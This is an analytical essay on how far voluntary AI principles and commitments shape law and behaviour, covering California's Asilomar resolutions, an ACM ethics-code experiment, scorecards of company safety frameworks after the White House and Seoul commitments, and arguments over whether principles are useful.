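Even the published standards have limited legal effect. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a company meets a requirement if it follows a harmonised standard that covers it. The Commission requests these standards from Europe's official standards bodies, and IEEE is not one of them. A robot maker could reach the top level of IEEE 7001 and still have to show separately that it complies with the Act.

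### From Asilomar to California

In 2018 Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced a concurrent resolution that reproduced all 23 Asilomar principles and supported them as "guiding values" for AI development and policy. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors and records that the resolution passed the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August. A concurrent resolution expresses the legislature's opinion and does not need the governor's signature.

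The Future of Life Institute, which was behind the principles, announced the vote in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). It called the resolution historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". In the announcement, Kiley said the endorsement would help "reinforce California's competitive edge", whereas Jessica Cussins, who led the institute's AI policy work, wanted norms to counteract dangerous race dynamics.

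A second resolution, ACR 96, followed in June 2023. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "virtually identical" to the first in an analysis for members, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). No organisation had registered support or opposition. According to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), the Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August, in a batch of uncontroversial items. The Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee on 23 August, and it went no further.

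The same day, California's Secretary of State filed a different resolution that both houses had adopted. It supported the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a set of principles from the Biden White House, according to LegiScan's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023). The record does not include a reason for the delay, but senators may have felt one statement of AI principles was enough for the year.

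The committee's analysis also suggests that people can endorse the principles without reading them closely. The resolution's author wrote that it included principles such as fairness, but none of the 23 principles is about fairness, and they mention it only in a research question about making legal systems fairer. The analyst wrote that the measure did not specifically address the threat of human extinction, although principle 21, which the analysis reprints, mentions "existential risks".

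In 2025 California passed SB 53, a binding law for frontier developers. Its findings credit an expert working group that the governor convened, and do not mention Asilomar. The law shares some aims with the Asilomar principles, such as planning for catastrophic risks, but this does not show that it drew on them.

The principles' second documented influence was on the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the letter asking for a six-month pause. The letter quotes principle 20, on managing advanced AI with care and resources, and uses it to criticise developers, saying that this level of planning "is not happening". A footnote gives the OECD's principles as an example of "ample legal precedent", although they are not legally binding. The letter also calls for new regulators, audits, certification and liability for harm. These demands resemble Scherer's and the European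 Parliament's, but the letter cites neither.

The letter drew 31,810 signatures, but it is weak evidence of how far the Asilomar principles travelled, because the same institute organised both.

### The other early documents

Asilomar principle 23 repeats Bostrom's common good principle almost unchanged. Nadella could turn his ideas into company policy himself. Microsoft published six principles in 2018 and later developed them into an internal standard. The administration that published the White House report left office three months later.

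In 2018 the UK government created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised ministers much as the standing commission proposed by the House of Commons committee would have. But the Royal Society and the British Academy had also recommended a new body to oversee the use of data in 2017, so the committee does not deserve sole credit. No citation links California's SB 813 to Scherer's proposed certificate, or the capability thresholds in company policies to Altman's proposed checkpoint.

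### An ethics code and 168 developers

A principle with no legal force could still matter if reading it changed how software developers behaved. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, most of them over 40.

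Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, most based on dilemmas programmers had posted online. For each, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

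The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, a developer could copy company data to a personal drive to work from home, or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 84% would have stayed late, both of those who saw the code (41 of 49) and of those who did not (47 of 56).

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because with about 50 professionals in each group, a gap of less than roughly 20 percentage points is hard to distinguish from chance. In the scenario about collecting users' data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose one of the options, compared with 46% of the others. That gap may be chance or a real effect. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment tested what a written code adds to such a reminder. Participants reported what they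 would do, but they might act differently under a deadline.

One of the scenarios McNamara and colleagues used resembled Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story would have written the cheating software, but some of the other students would have. The researchers had not assigned this knowledge at random, so students who follow the news may simply be more careful. But a memorable case with a $30 billion bill may also influence people more than a general rule does.

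The result does not apply directly to companies. A developer in the experiment lost nothing by ignoring the code, but a company that breaks a public promise may face bad publicity.

### Companies scored against their promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked how many of these the companies could show they had kept. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, as recorded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the published frameworks. The Future of Life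 Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more broadly.

| Study | Who did the scoring | What they scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford | 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no points | Average 53%; OpenAI highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Staff of SaferAI, a non-profit | 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria | Median 18%; Anthropic highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8% |
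| Future of Life Institute | Seven outside experts | 9 companies on 37 indicators | Anthropic highest with C+; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed |

For the White House study, two researchers separately scored each company on each point. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. They used only what each company had published by the end of 2024, so a zero means that they found no public proof, and the company may have kept its promise privately. This matters most for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because describing a defence in detail can help a thief.

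Companies nevertheless scored worst on security. Eleven scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) scored two out of three. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because the average would be 20.8% even if all five companies above zero had scored two out of three.

The highest score, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because half the companies made no models that generate sound or images and received most of the points automatically. Every company also received the point for reporting what its models can do, which most would want to advertise anyway. The scores therefore measure what companies did after making their promises, but not how much of it the promises caused.

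Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because outsiders can count published frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, some companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, sixteen agreed to do so at Seoul, and four more joined later. Their deadline was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. That November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework.

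Only twelve of the twenty companies kept their promise, but the commitments may still have been effective in changing behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced over half of the existing frameworks in 2025, after the commitments. Some of these companies might have written a framework anyway, since the EU and California were preparing rules that would require something similar.

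In February 2025, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, judged that most of the original sixteen companies had missed some part of the promise. It named Meta, Mistral and xAI, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks low marks, but these should be read with some caution because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. They graded what the frameworks commit companies to, not whether companies complied.

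The Index's scorer, the Future of Life Institute, is the least neutral. It campaigns against superintelligence, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. One of them, Mistral, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to add their own safeguards.

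*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming 2025) announced the previous edition of the grades, which covered eight of the nine companies. Since then, four companies have dropped a grade or more, and only Meta has risen. The best grade for existential safety was D+.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain danger levels. This finding depends less than others on the reviewers' opinions. The Seoul signatories had promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. If a company now allows itself to continue because a competitor would, it has arguably abandoned the most important part of that promise.

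### Whether principles are useful

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that lists of AI principles imitate medical ethics without the institutions that make it work. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, have a long professional history and tested ways of applying their principles, and can lose their licence. AI developers had none of these things in common, and he thought agreement on words such as "fairness" could conceal deep political disagreement. Luke Munn went further in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), calling the principles meaningless, isolated from the industry they address, and toothless. A related complaint is that companies promote principles to delay legislation.

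Björn Lundgren replied to Munn with *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023). Defenders of guidelines argue that they can be useful without being enforceable, because they prepare the vocabulary and expectations that legislators later use.

California's resolution is the most vulnerable to the charge of vagueness. It expresses support for guiding values, so nobody can break it, which may be why 74 members voted for it and none against. Parts of the White House commitments are also vague. For example, Wang and colleagues had to devise their own test for the promise to empower trust and safety teams. They recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The Seoul commitment to publish a framework was specific enough that eight companies visibly broke it.

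IEEE's approach is the best answer to the same criticism. Its working group turned a general call for transparency into levels that a tester can check, which supplies a method for applying a principle, one of the things Mittelstadt found missing. The standard does not supply the professional accountability he also found missing, because no developer can lose a licence for ignoring it.

Some evidence from Europe supports the charge of delay. The European Parliament asked for legislation in 2017, and the Commission spent the next two years on expert groups and guidelines before proposing the AI Act in 2021. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the High-Level Expert Group, complained in 2019 that industry members had got "red lines" removed from its guidelines, including those on autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The AI Act later prohibited some forms of social scoring,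 making it stricter than the guidelines on that point, but it excludes military systems.

The same history supports Lundgren. The guidelines' seven requirements are in the Act's preamble, and several became duties in its articles. Legislators could start their definition of an AI system from the OECD's wording, which governments had already negotiated. Those two years probably both delayed legislation and helped prepare it, and nobody can say how soon a law would have passed without them.

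The case that voluntary commitments delayed regulation is stronger in the United States. Companies intended their White House commitments to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress had passed no such law, and the next agreement, the White House Accord, was also voluntary. But the commitments may not have caused the delay, since President Trump opposed regulating AI for other reasons.

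Japan's route only partly fits Lundgren's reply, because it prepared governments to discuss the subject but contributed little traceable wording. Even that much influence is hard to find in California. SB 53 came seven years after the first resolution, and the law's main terms, such as "frontier developer" and "critical safety incident", do not appear in the 23 principles.
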